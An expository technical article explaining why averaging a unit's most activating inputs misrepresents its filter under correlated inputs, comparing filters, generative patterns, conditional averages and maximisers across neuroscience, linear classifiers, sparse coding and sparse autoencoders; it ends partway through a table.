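# Why averaging a unit's most activating inputs misleads, and how generating inputs from a model corrects it

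## Receptive fields and the average of the inputs that excite a unit

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to show it many inputs and average the ones that excite it most. Neuroscientists have done roughly this since the 1960s, and researchers who study artificial neural networks do much the same with their units. The method takes little effort and requires no prior guess about what the neuron is for. Its known fault is that the average mixes the pattern that drives the neuron with whatever usually accompanies that pattern, because the parts of nearly every photograph or sound recording vary together.

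Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, trained a two-layer statistical model on speech and on environmental sounds. To work out what units in the second layer had learned, they ran the whole training set through the model and picked out the 25 excerpts that drew the strongest positive response from a unit. Listening to the excerpts was sometimes enough. For one unit, all 25 were vowels spoken by men. Averaging the excerpts seems more objective than listening to them. Details peculiar to one excerpt fade and details that most of them share stand out, which gives a single picture of what the unit seems to detect.

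The average can mislead when the dataset is speech. Suppose a unit responds only to energy near 400 hertz. A voice produces energy at a base frequency and at whole multiples of it, called harmonics. Any voice with a harmonic at 400 hertz also has harmonics at 800 and 1,200, since multiples of 400 are also multiples of the base frequency. The 25 speech excerpts that excite this unit most will therefore usually have energy at 800 and 1,200 hertz too, and their average will show a stack of bands. Someone looking at that average would conclude that the unit detects voices, because it doesn't show which of the bands excites the unit.

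### Units, receptive fields and filters

A "unit" here can be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or a learned feature in a statistical model, as long as its activity is a number computed from the input. A unit's receptive field describes which parts of the input raise its activity and which lower it.

Charles Sherrington introduced the term "receptive field" in 1906 for the part of the body surface from which a reflex could be elicited (Sharpee, 2013, *Computational Identification of Receptive Fields*). In the late 1930s, H. K. Hartline applied it to vision. He recorded from ganglion cells, the output cells of the eye, in frogs, and used the term for the area of the retina where a spot of light could make a given cell fire. Unlike those frog cells, cat ganglion cells fire even without stimulation. In 1953, Stephen Kuffler found that light could lower their firing rate as well as raise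 it, with light at the edge of the field opposing the effect of light at the centre.

In maps like Hartline's, the outline of a receptive field depends on the spot of light used as well as on the cell. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, note that a spot 100 times brighter may yield a field ten times larger. The cell's sensitivity at each location, which amounts to a list of weights, is a better candidate for a fixed property of the cell.

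The linear-nonlinear model turns that idea into a formula. Write the input as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$, one for each pixel of an image, or for each combination of frequency and moment in a sound. The unit's response is then

$$r(x) = f(w \cdot x) = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i x_i\right).$$

The weights $w$ are the unit's filter. The function $f$ is fixed and usually simple, such as one that sets negative sums to zero or levels off when the sum gets large. An artificial neuron in the first layer of an ordinary network has exactly this form. For a biological neuron, it is a widely used approximation. In hearing research, the version with weights over frequency and time is called the spectrotemporal receptive field, and the review *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex* describes it as the dominant computational tool. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*,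 Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues add a random spike generator at the end, with $r(x)$ as its rate.

### Two averages

An experimenter can observe $x$ and the response, and wants $w$. The spike-triggered average is the mean of the stimuli that preceded a neuron's spikes, less the mean $\bar{x}$ of all the stimuli:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x(t_n) - \bar{x},$$

where $N$ is the number of spikes and $x(t_n)$ is the stimulus in a short window before the $n$-th of them. A stimulus that three spikes follow enters the sum three times. The same quantity is therefore a mean in which each stimulus counts in proportion to the response, and in that form it also works for a unit without spikes, provided its activity is never negative. For inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)}$ with responses $r_1, \dots, r_M$,

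$$A = \frac{\sum_{m} r_m\, x^{(m)}}{\sum_{m} r_m} - \bar{x}.$$

The top-activating average ranks the inputs by response and keeps the $k$ highest:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \,\in\, \text{top } k} x^{(m)} - \bar{x}.$$

The spike-triggered average $A$ and the top-activating average $T_k$ can be very different, though people easily treat them as interchangeable. Suppose 25 inputs in a dataset produce a response of 10, another 10,000 produce a response of 1, and the rest produce none. The 25 strongest inputs carry about 2.4% of the weight in $A$ (250 out of 10,250) but all of the weight in $T_k$ with $k = 25$, which leaves out the 10,000 weaker inputs that also excited the unit.

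The number of examples also differs. Sharpee describes a typical experiment as having about a thousand spikes for a map of about a hundred points, or ten spikes per estimated number, and Schwartz and colleagues report that recordings in visual cortex typically needed at least a hundred spikes per number. A first-layer pattern in the model of Młynarski and McDermott spans 65 frequency channels and 65 time steps, or 4,225 numbers. Twenty-five excerpts are very few for estimating that many numbers, yet a mean of 25 natural sounds tends to look clean. This is partly because neighbouring values in a natural sound rise and fall together, so the errors in the mean are also smooth and hard to recognise as errors.

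### From white noise to natural stimuli

Egbert de Boer and Paul Kuyper introduced the spike-triggered average in 1968, in research on hearing. Their stimulus was white noise, which avoids this problem because every value varies independently of every other. The visual equivalent is the "snow" on a television set between channels. De Boer and Kuyper called the method "triggered correlation", but "reverse correlation" became the usual name because the calculation works back from each spike to the stimulus before it.

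Ringach and Shapley describe how Erich Sutter applied the method to the cat's visual cortex in 1975, apparently the first such calculation for a cortical cell. He recorded the position of a dot on an oscilloscope on one tape and the neuron's spikes on another, then played the tapes back with a delay between them so that each spike triggered a camera. Repeated exposures added up the images on the film. In 1987 Judson Jones and Larry Palmer mapped the receptive fields of cells in the same area in detail by flashing small bars at random places and averaging what had been on the screen 50 milliseconds before each spike.

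A theorem justifies the use of white noise. For a linear-nonlinear unit with one filter, the spike-triggered average converges on that filter, up to a scale factor, if the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning that any two stimuli of equal length (the root of the summed squares of their values) are equally likely. Gaussian white noise meets this condition. The nonlinearity must also shift the mean of the stimuli that trigger spikes, which rules out a unit that simply squares its input. *Biases in white noise analysis due to non-Poisson spike generation* (Pillow and Simoncelli, 2002) also mentions practical advantages of white noise, including that it explores a large part of the space of inputs and tolerates drift in a neuron's responsiveness.

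However, they also simulated a neuron with a known filter and a voltage that builds up, leaks away, and resets to zero after each spike. Even with white noise, the spike-triggered average differed from the filter, and the difference grew as the leak became slower. An experimenter can therefore rely on the theorem only as far as the model of the neuron holds.

Although a theorem supports the use of white noise, there are reasons to give it up, mostly that many neurons hardly respond to it. Some cells in the second visual area prefer angles, arcs or crossing lines, and white noise almost never contains an arc. Songbirds have neurons selective for the bird's own song. *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons* (Theunissen, David and colleagues, 2001) gives two arguments against white noise. The first is that a neuron that responds weakly yields an estimate too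 noisy to use. The second is that even a neuron that responds well may yield a receptive field that fails to predict its responses to natural stimuli, because complex stimuli can push it into a different working range. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, start from the field's aim of understanding how the brain processes the stimuli an animal actually meets. Natural stimuli can also save recording time. In one comparison in visual cortex, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, natural images needed far fewer presentations than white noise to recover similar filters, though they also produced some spurious ones.

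Theunissen's second point has experimental support. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, played artificial ripples and the calls of the animal's own species to the same neurons in auditory cortex. They matched the two sets of sounds in spectral content, average power and modulation spectrum. The calls gave significant receptive fields for 62% of the cells and the ripples for 68%, but for many cells the two fields differed in shape by more than a simulated linear neuron would predict. Some of the difference therefore comes from the neuron processing the two kinds of sound differently, rather than from the stimuli alone.

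Still, the stimuli alone cause considerable error. *Probing feature selectivity of neurons in primary visual cortex with natural stimuli* (2004) reports that reverse correlation with natural stimuli significantly distorted the filters for most of the cells where it produced any filter.

Researchers carried this practice over to artificial networks with little change. A researcher runs a dataset of photographs or recordings through a network, ranks the inputs by one unit's activity, and looks at the highest-ranked ones. This avoids several of the biologist's difficulties, because the unit has no spikes, usually gives the same number each time for the same input, and doesn't fatigue, so the researcher can test a million images. The reason for using natural inputs still applies, since a unit that learned from photographs may respond little to random noise. The researcher could compute the response-weighted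 average over all million images, but people tend to look at only the top few, probably because a person can look through 25 examples but not a million.

### How the parts of an input vary together

The input covariance is the matrix $C$ that records, for every pair of positions $i$ and $j$ in the input, how far they move together across the dataset:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(x^{(m)}_i - \bar{x}_i\right)\left(x^{(m)}_j - \bar{x}_j\right).$$

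In the covariance matrix of white noise, every off-diagonal entry is zero, apart from chance. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually fall on the same surface under the same light, so their covariance is large and positive. If two such pixels each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, their sum has a variance of 3.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2. The dataset therefore tests a unit's response to overall brightness far more thoroughly than its response to fine contrast. Sharpee gives a simple example in which a neuron fires whenever the light at one location passes a threshold. The average of the inputs that excite it peaks at that location but also has significant values at the locations around it, even though the light there doesn't affect the neuron.

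In images, the large entries of $C$ mostly link close neighbours, so the error looks like blur and is easy to dismiss. In speech, $C$ also links distant channels. The channels at 400 and 800 hertz have many others between them, but their entry is positive because a voice drives both. The average can then show an extra band far from the real one, which could be mistaken for a finding.

The early visual system may also preserve such correlations. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues, 2025) traces redundancy in the retina's output to nonlinear receptive fields, whereas the efficient coding hypothesis predicts that the retina discards these correlations.

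### Building an input from patterns

All of this treats a unit as something that takes an input and returns a number. A generative model runs in the other direction. It specifies how an input comes about from hidden variables, the latents, and so defines a probability distribution over inputs. Sparse coding is a simple example. It treats each input as a sum of a few patterns, each scaled by a coefficient:

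$$x = \sum_{i} s_i\,\varphi_i + \text{noise}.$$

The coefficient $s_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\varphi_i$ is its generative pattern, which the latent adds to the input when it is active. "Sparse" means that for any given input, nearly all the coefficients are at or near zero. Similarly, a piano has 88 keys, each with its own sound, but a chord is the sum of only three or four of those sounds, each scaled by how hard the player struck the key.

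The model learns its patterns during training, which alternates between finding coefficients for a sound, given the current patterns, and adjusting the patterns to reproduce the sound better. Młynarski and McDermott used a version of this procedure for their first layer, with 128 patterns that could begin at any moment and coefficients that could not be negative. Training on speech produced single harmonics, stacks of harmonics, frequency sweeps and clicks, while training on environmental sounds produced hisses and noise-like patterns but no harmonic stacks.

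To encode a new sound, the model searches for small coefficients that reproduce it closely. If one latent's pattern already accounts for a patch of sound, another latent whose pattern would also fit adds little, so its coefficient stays small. A latent is still a unit in the sense above, because its activity is a number computed from the input. But that number also depends on the other latents, so it is not simply a weighted sum of the input passed through a function.

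Sparse coding also assumes that the latents are independent of one another, but they are not when the input is natural sound. Młynarski and McDermott found that the latents' activities were uncorrelated over short times when the input was white noise. An owl's call, a hammer blow and a stretch of speech each produced strong correlations, in a pattern that differed from sound to sound. For instance, representing a vowel with a wavering pitch requires many harmonic patterns at once.

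A physiologist who averages the stimuli before a neuron's spikes has no independent way to check the result. In this model, the average for a first-layer latent can be checked against the latent's pattern, $\varphi_i$, because the pattern is part of the model. Młynarski and McDermott compared the mean of the sounds that strongly activated such a latent with its pattern, and the two differed greatly.

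## Four things that a unit's preferred pattern can mean

Whether that difference is an error depends on what someone wants the average to show. The average can accurately describe the sounds that accompany strong activity in a latent, but it misrepresents what the latent itself adds to a sound. "Preferred pattern" can refer to either of these or to two other things, and all four agree only in special cases.

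- The filter $w$, the unit's list of weights, determines how the response changes when one part of the input changes and the rest stays fixed.
- The generative pattern $\varphi$ is what a latent adds to the input when it is active. It exists only where there is a generative model.
- The conditional average is the mean input given that the unit is active, less the mean of all inputs. It depends on the dataset as well as on the unit. The top-activating average estimates it for a very strict standard of "active".
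- The maximiser is the input of fixed size that activates the unit most. The limit on size is necessary because doubling the input to a linear unit doubles its response, so an unlimited search would never end.

For a linear unit, the maximiser is the filter at a different scale. Write $\theta$ for the angle between $w$ and $x$, and $\|x\|$ for the length of $x$. The response is then

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta.$$

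If every candidate input has length $c$, only the angle can vary. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the best input points in the same direction as $w$:

$$x^{*} = c\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

A linear-nonlinear unit has the same maximiser as long as its function $f$ keeps rising. If $f$ levels off, many inputs can produce the same maximum response.

### What a classifier's weights show

A filter and a generative pattern can be very different even when everything is linear. The standard demonstration is *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). Neuroscientists often record brain activity from many electrodes, or many points in a scan, and train a classifier to tell two conditions apart, such as imagining moving the left hand or the right. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the channels,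 so it is a unit whose filter is those weights. Many researchers read a large weight as a sign that the brain region under that channel takes part in the task, which Haufe and colleagues call a widespread misconception.

A backward model computes the signals of interest from the recordings, $\hat{s} = W^{\top}x$, and each column of $W$ is a filter. A forward model describes how the recordings arise from the signals, $x = As + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each column of $A$ is a generative pattern that gives the strength and sign with which one signal appears in each channel.

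In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second channel records the distractor alone, $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the best filter is $(1, -1)$. But the signal reaches only channel 1, so its pattern is $(1, 0)$. The filter's weight on channel 2 only cancels the distractor.

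A cancelling weight can be larger than the weight on the channel that carries the signal. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two conditions. Channel 1 has a mean of 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has a mean of zero in both. Within each condition, noise gives channel 1 a variance of 1.02 and channel 2 a variance of 0.15, with a covariance of −0.30 between them. Channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, and channel 2 at 0.04, which differs from zero only by chance. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, with weights proportional to $(1, 2)$.

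Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, the only informative channel, because the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions. Adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ leaves the gap between the conditions unchanged but reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to $1.02 + 4(0.15) - 4(0.30) = 0.42$.

### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, in which the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signals. Its patterns are

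$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data (the input covariance $C$) and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance of the estimated signals. Because $\hat{s} = W^{\top}x$, the product $\Sigma_x W$ is the covariance between each channel and each estimated signal. The inverse of $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ then takes out the scale of the estimated signals and any correlation among them. This amounts to a regression of each channel on the estimated signals, so an entry of $A$ is the average rise in one channel when one signal rises by 1 and the other signals stay the same.

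The two-channel classifier makes a good check. Across both conditions together, channel 1 has a variance of $1.02 + 1.5^2 = 3.27$, so

$$\Sigma_x \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the classifier's output is also 2.67, and dividing by it gives $(1, 0)$, so the channel with the larger weight has a value of zero in the pattern. If the channels were uncorrelated and equally variable, as in white noise, the formula would only rescale the filter, and one could read the weights as a pattern.

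Haufe and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, with 100 datasets of 64 channels in which a weak signal and a strong distractor overlapped in one corner of a grid. The weights of a plain classifier correlated with the signal's true pattern at 0.44. Two common penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the same classifiers' weights into patterns raised the correlations to 0.96 or more. One of the penalties sets most weights to zero, which makes a filter easier to inspect, but a filter with few nonzero weights can still extract a signal that appears in many channels.

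The covariance between each channel and the condition did about as well as the converted patterns, without a classifier. For a classifier fitted by least squares, the two are equivalent, because the converted pattern is proportional to the difference between the mean recordings in the two conditions. This is a difference between conditional averages, so the result seems to support averaging inputs.

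However, the conditional average equals the generative pattern here only because the signal and the distractor are independent. Suppose the task affects the heartbeat, so that $d$ averages 0.5 whenever $s$ is 1. The filter is still $(1, -1)$, because subtraction recovers the signal, and the pattern is still $(1, 0)$, because the signal reaches only channel 1. But the mean recording when $s$ is 1 is now $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is nonzero in channel 2 even though the signal never reaches that channel.

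The conversion formula gives the same $(1.5, 0.5)$ if the backward model extracts only $s$. If the model also extracts the heartbeat, with a filter of $(0, 1)$, the inverse covariance separates the two and the formula returns $(1, 0)$. So correcting for co-activation also requires a correct account of the other signals. Haufe and colleagues warn that the map of one brain process will typically also highlight channels that belong to any process correlated with it. They add that you can't tell from data analysis whether such a correlation is natural or comes from the design of the experiment.

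For a single signal, the formula multiplies the filter $w$ by $C$ and rescales the result. When the inputs are Gaussian, the spike-triggered average of a linear-nonlinear unit is also proportional to $Cw$. Haufe and colleagues introduce the factor $C$ on purpose, but a physiologist who wants $w$ regards it as a distortion. For the 400-hertz unit, $Cw$ includes the extra harmonics, which rise and fall with the unit's activity but don't excite the unit.

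Researchers face the same choice when they study artificial networks. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that represents a concept, and researchers often take it from the weights of a linear classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that these weights predict well whether the concept is present but estimate its direction poorly, and that patterns estimate it better.

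The direction matters most to someone who wants to change the activity rather than read it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied internal states from a language model's written reasoning into a run in which it had to answer directly, and recorded which states led to the right answer. A linear classifier could separate the helpful states from the others. To steer the model, they used the means of the two groups rather than the classifier's weights, citing Haufe and colleagues for the reason. Rotating one state towards a direction built this way raised the mean accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85% over 25 tasks. This shows that directions built from means can work, but building each one required the correct answer to its question, and averaging the directions for a task gave no improvement.

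### Units that compete to explain an input

In sparse coding, the gap between filter and pattern comes from the way the model finds its coefficients. Olshausen (2001), in *Visual Systems*, describes the procedure as a loop. The model subtracts its current reconstruction from the image, compares the remainder with each pattern, and adjusts the coefficients accordingly. The drive to coefficient $s_i$ is

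$$\varphi_i \cdot \Big(x - \sum_j s_j\varphi_j\Big) = \varphi_i \cdot x - \sum_j (\varphi_i \cdot \varphi_j)\, s_j,$$

and a separate term pulls every coefficient towards zero to keep the code sparse. The product $\varphi_i \cdot x$ measures how well the pattern matches the image. The sum removes whatever the active latents already account for, in proportion to the overlap between their patterns and $\varphi_i$. This is what researchers mean when they say that units compete to explain the input.

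A two-pixel image shows the consequence. Let latent 1 have the pattern $(1, 0)$ and latent 2 the pattern $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let the image be exactly the pattern of latent 2. The pattern of latent 1 has a dot product of 0.6 with this image, although latent 1 contributed nothing to it. Once latent 2 accounts for the image, the drive to latent 1 disappears. Ignoring the pull towards zero, the coefficient of latent 1 is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $(1, -0.75)$. This sum is 1 for latent 1's own pattern and $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$ for the pattern of latent 2. Reverse correlation with white noise would return $(1, -0.75)$, which has a negative part that the pattern $(1, 0)$ lacks. The negative weight is part of how the unit responds, so the experimenter would have made no mistake.

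Adding a latent 3 with the pattern $(0.6, -0.8)$ makes the code overcomplete, meaning that it has more patterns than the input has dimensions. The weights for latent 1 are then $(1, 0.75)$ in images where latents 1 and 3 are active, and $(1, -0.75)$ in images where latents 1 and 2 are active. More light on the second pixel therefore raises the coefficient of latent 1 in the first case and lowers it in the second. No single filter describes such a unit, and reverse correlation returns a mixture of its filters.

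In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) propose that this kind of competition between overlapping patterns could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists find in simple cells. Simple cells are the neurons in primary visual cortex that come closest to the linear-nonlinear model.

The model in Olshausen's 2001 account learned 200 patterns from natural images of 12 by 12 pixels, which made it about twice overcomplete. He mapped one latent by reverse correlation, using 1,440 trials of white noise, and compared its coefficients with the responses a linear unit would give. The coefficient tended to be smaller than the linear response when that response was small, and larger when it was large. Simple cells show a similar nonlinearity, but a fixed function applied to the output of a linear filter could also produce it. Olshausen notes that it would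 take more complicated experiments to tell the two explanations apart. A good fit from a linear-nonlinear model is therefore weak evidence that a neuron doesn't compete with its neighbours.

### Encoder weights and decoder weights

Researchers now use a relative of sparse coding to study language models. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers $x$ that represents the activity at one point in a network, turns it into a much longer list of features that are mostly zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

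$$z = \sigma(W^{\top}x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most values to zero, and $b$ is a list of constants. Column $i$ of the encoder $W$ is the filter of feature $i$. Column $i$ of the decoder $D$ is the feature's generative pattern, because the feature adds that column to the reconstruction when active.

The encoder replaces the loop of sparse coding with a single step, so it can only approximate the competition between features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that the errors are largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. These are also the cases where a good filter and a good pattern differ most.

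Many earlier autoencoders forced the encoder and decoder weights to be equal. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, let the two differ and found that they did. Three of the features they studied respond to different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. These features have similar decoder weights, but their encoder weights point further apart. This helps distinguish the three kinds of text, much as the weight of −0.75 keeps latent 1 inactive when the image is the pattern of latent 2.

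The size of the gap varies from one autoencoder to another. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between each feature's encoder and decoder weights in his replication. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find an average of about 0.8 in a public set of autoencoders for the model Gemma 2 9B, and much lower values in a set for Llama 3.1 8B.

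Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, tested whether the encoder serves to keep features from activating one another. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on a small language model. When the encoder and decoder had to share weights of fixed length, with no added constants, features that were often active together mostly had nearly perpendicular decoder patterns. With separate weights, the decoder patterns of such features often overlapped, but the product of one feature's encoder weights with the other's decoder pattern stayed close to zero. Adding one feature's pattern to the activity therefore barely changed the other feature's score.

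A feature can also seem meaningful or meaningless depending on whether it is judged by its encoder or decoder weights. Liu and Deng checked whether each feature's weights picked out a coherent group of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. When they used decoder weights, almost no features in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B passed, but over half of those in the last layer did. When they used encoder weights, the trend reversed, with very high pass rates in the first layers and almost no passes after the first third of the network. When the inputs are images, researchers can look at the weights directly. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) displays the encoder weights of a standard autoencoder for pictures of digits. Most of them resemble faint noise, and the recognisable structure is in the decoder weights.

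However, decoder weights are not necessarily the true pattern. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* uses artificial data in which the true features are known. When a general feature and a specific one occur together, the latent for the general feature can fail to activate because the specific latent has absorbed its direction. The specific latent's decoder pattern then includes the general feature too, so co-occurrence contaminates it much as it contaminates an average. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights fixed this in the toy data. Some of the difference between encoder and decoder weights in real autoencoders may therefore come from a training flaw rather than from the encoder's skill at detecting features.

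### Whether a unit has a preferred pattern at all

A sceptic could argue that units don't have a well-defined preferred pattern. Real neurons aren't linear, the effective weights of a latent in an overcomplete code change from image to image, and some units respond equally well to inputs that look nothing alike. Olshausen remarks that even physiologists have no precise definition of a receptive field. They often use the term for a neuron's linear weights, but the field they measure also reflects nonlinearities in the neuron and the influence of other neurons.

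This is a good objection to the phrase "preferred pattern", but it affects the four objects to different degrees. Any unit that is sometimes active has a conditional average, although for a unit with several preferred inputs the average may resemble none of them. Such a unit can also have several maximisers, each of which is still a fact about the unit. The objection is more serious for the filter, because outside the linear-nonlinear model a researcher can report only how the response changes around one particular input, or which weights best fit one particular dataset. The generative pattern doesn't require the unit's response to be linear, since a latent in sparse coding adds the same $\varphi_i$ whatever the other latents do. However, a neuron in the auditory cortex doesn't come with a generative model, so any pattern a researcher assigns to it rests on a hypothesis about what the neuron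 represents.

The objection also shows that whether an average is misleading depends on what it is meant to estimate. The mean of the 25 speech excerpts that most excite the 400-hertz unit accurately shows what those excerpts have in common, but it is a poor guide to which frequencies one would have to remove to silence the unit.

The same holds for filters and patterns. An engineer building a brain-computer interface needs the filter $(1, 2)$. Replacing it with the pattern $(1, 0)$ would lower the output's correlation with the person's intention from 0.92 to 0.83. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because the filter gives its largest weight to a place with no signal.

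## How correlated inputs distort the average

With white noise, the average recovers the direction of a unit's filter $w$ because the stimuli are spherically symmetric, which natural inputs are not. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) pairs each stimulus with its mirror image across the line through $w$. The two have the same length, so under spherical symmetry they occur equally often. They also have the same dot product with $w$, so the unit responds equally to both. Their sum points along $w$ because the parts at right angles to $w$ cancel. The whole average is made up of such pairs, so it points along $w$ too.

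Two neighbouring pixels, each measured from its mean brightness, might each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. A unit with the filter $w = (1, -0.5)$ is excited by light on the first pixel and inhibited by light on the second. The mirror image of the input $(1, 1)$ is $(-0.2, -1.4)$, and the unit's weighted sum is 0.5 for both. But if the inputs are Gaussian, $(1, 1)$ is about five times as common as its mirror image, because one pixel is rarely very dark while its neighbour is near average. The parts of the two inputs perpendicular to $w$ therefore no longer cancel, and the average moves away from the direction of $w$.

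### From the filter to $Cw$

For Gaussian inputs, the new direction is easy to derive. Write $u = w \cdot x$ for the weighted sum, which is the only thing about the input that affects the response, and $E$ for a mean over the dataset. Assume that every input has a mean of zero. The covariance between pixel $i$ and $u$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(x_i, \sum_j w_j x_j\Big) = \sum_j C_{ij} w_j = (Cw)_i,$$

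and the variance of $u$ is $\sigma^2 = w^{\top} C w$. A regression of each pixel on $u$ then splits the input into two parts:

$$x = \frac{Cw}{\sigma^2}\,u + e.$$

The remainder $e$ is uncorrelated with $u$ by construction. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated also means independent, so $e$ averages to zero at every value of $u$. It therefore drops out of the response-weighted mean, whatever the function $f$:

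$$A = \frac{E[f(u)\,x]}{E[f(u)]} = \frac{Cw}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{E[u f(u)]}{E[f(u)]}.$$

The last fraction is a single number, so the average is a multiple of $Cw$. The nonlinearity can only change the average's length, or reverse its direction if the unit responds more to negative sums than to positive ones.

The result goes back to research on electrical signals. Bussgang (1952) proved in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals* that if one of two Gaussian signals passes through a device that distorts its amplitude, their cross-correlation is multiplied by a constant but keeps its shape, "no matter how severe" the distortion is. He suggested using this to build a simpler correlator. With one signal clipped to two fixed levels, the machine only has to switch the other on and off instead of multiplying the two continuously. Here, one signal is the brightness of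 a pixel, the other is $u$, and the distorting device is $f$.

In the two-pixel example,

$$Cw = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second pixel inhibits the unit but has a positive value in the average, so it appears to excite the unit. The choice of nonlinearity does not affect this. The average is $(0.71, 0.36)$ if the unit outputs 1 for any positive sum and 0 otherwise, $(1.12, 0.56)$ if it outputs positive sums unchanged, and $(1.43, 0.71)$ if it squares them.

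The sign changes because most of the inputs that excite this unit are bright on both pixels. The shortest input that gives a weighted sum of 2 is $(1.6, -0.8)$, which has the shape of the filter. The input $(2.67, 1.33)$ also gives a sum of 2. Its first pixel has to be brighter to make up for the inhibition from the second, but that input is about 17 times as common because the two pixels tend to be bright together.

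The error in the average depends on the second weight. If the unit ignored the second pixel, the average would give that pixel 0.8 times the value of the first. A weight of −0.8 would appear as zero, so a strongly inhibitory pixel would seem irrelevant. Only weights below −0.8 would appear negative. Haufe and colleagues give the reverse warning about classifiers, where the sign of a weight doesn't indicate whether a channel's signal rises or falls with the experimental condition.

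Splitting the filter into brightness and contrast gives another view of the same error:

$$w = 0.25\,(1, 1) + 0.75\,(1, -1), \qquad Cw = 0.45\,(1, 1) + 0.15\,(1, -1).$$

Multiplying by $C$ scales the brightness part by 1.8 and the contrast part by 0.2, in line with how much each varies in the dataset. So a filter that is three parts contrast to one part brightness produces an average that is three parts brightness to one part contrast.

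The angle between $w$ and $Cw$ is 53 degrees here, the largest possible for two equally variable inputs with a correlation of 0.8. The sine of the largest possible angle equals the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.95 the limit is 72 degrees. The angle always stays below 90 degrees because $w \cdot Cw = \sigma^2$ is positive. $Cw$ points in the same direction as $w$ only when $w$ is an eigenvector of $C$, meaning that $C$ stretches or shrinks it without turning it. For example, a unit that measures pure contrast, with $w = (1, -1)$, has $Cw = (0.2, -0.2)$, which is shorter but has the same direction.

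With more pixels, the same product $Cw$ makes a unit's receptive field look wider than it is. Suppose a row of pixels has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between pixels two apart, and so on. If a unit has a weight of 1 on one pixel and zero elsewhere, $Cw$ is the column of $C$ for that pixel. Its values peak at 1 on that pixel, fall by the same factor of 0.9 with each step in either direction, and stay above half the peak for six pixels on each side. The average therefore shows a blob 13 pixels wide at half its peak, although the unit depends on only one pixel.

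The average also misleads for a unit that compares two adjacent pixels, with weights 1 and −1. Its $Cw$ is 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on moving out from the positive pixel, and the values on the other side are the negatives of these. The unit therefore appears to compare two regions, each about seven pixels wide. Under the same nonlinearity, the pattern's peak is only 0.22 times as high as the one-pixel unit's, so it takes many more examples to distinguish the pattern from noise.

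### Keeping only the strongest responses

For Gaussian inputs, a stricter selection doesn't change the direction of the error, even though the inputs that excite a unit most might seem likely to contain its preferred pattern most purely.

If $f$ is an increasing function, ranking inputs by response is the same as ranking them by $u$. In a large dataset, the top-activating average is then the mean of all inputs for which $u$ exceeds some threshold $t$. The regression above still applies, and $e$ still averages to zero, so only the mean of $u$ above the threshold remains to be calculated:

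$$T = \frac{Cw}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{n(t/\sigma)}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of inputs above the threshold and $n(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the standard normal density. The threshold appears only in the second fraction, so it affects the length of the average but not its direction. The averages for the two-pixel unit are as follows.

| Inputs in the average | First pixel | Second pixel | Angle from the filter |
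|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 53° |
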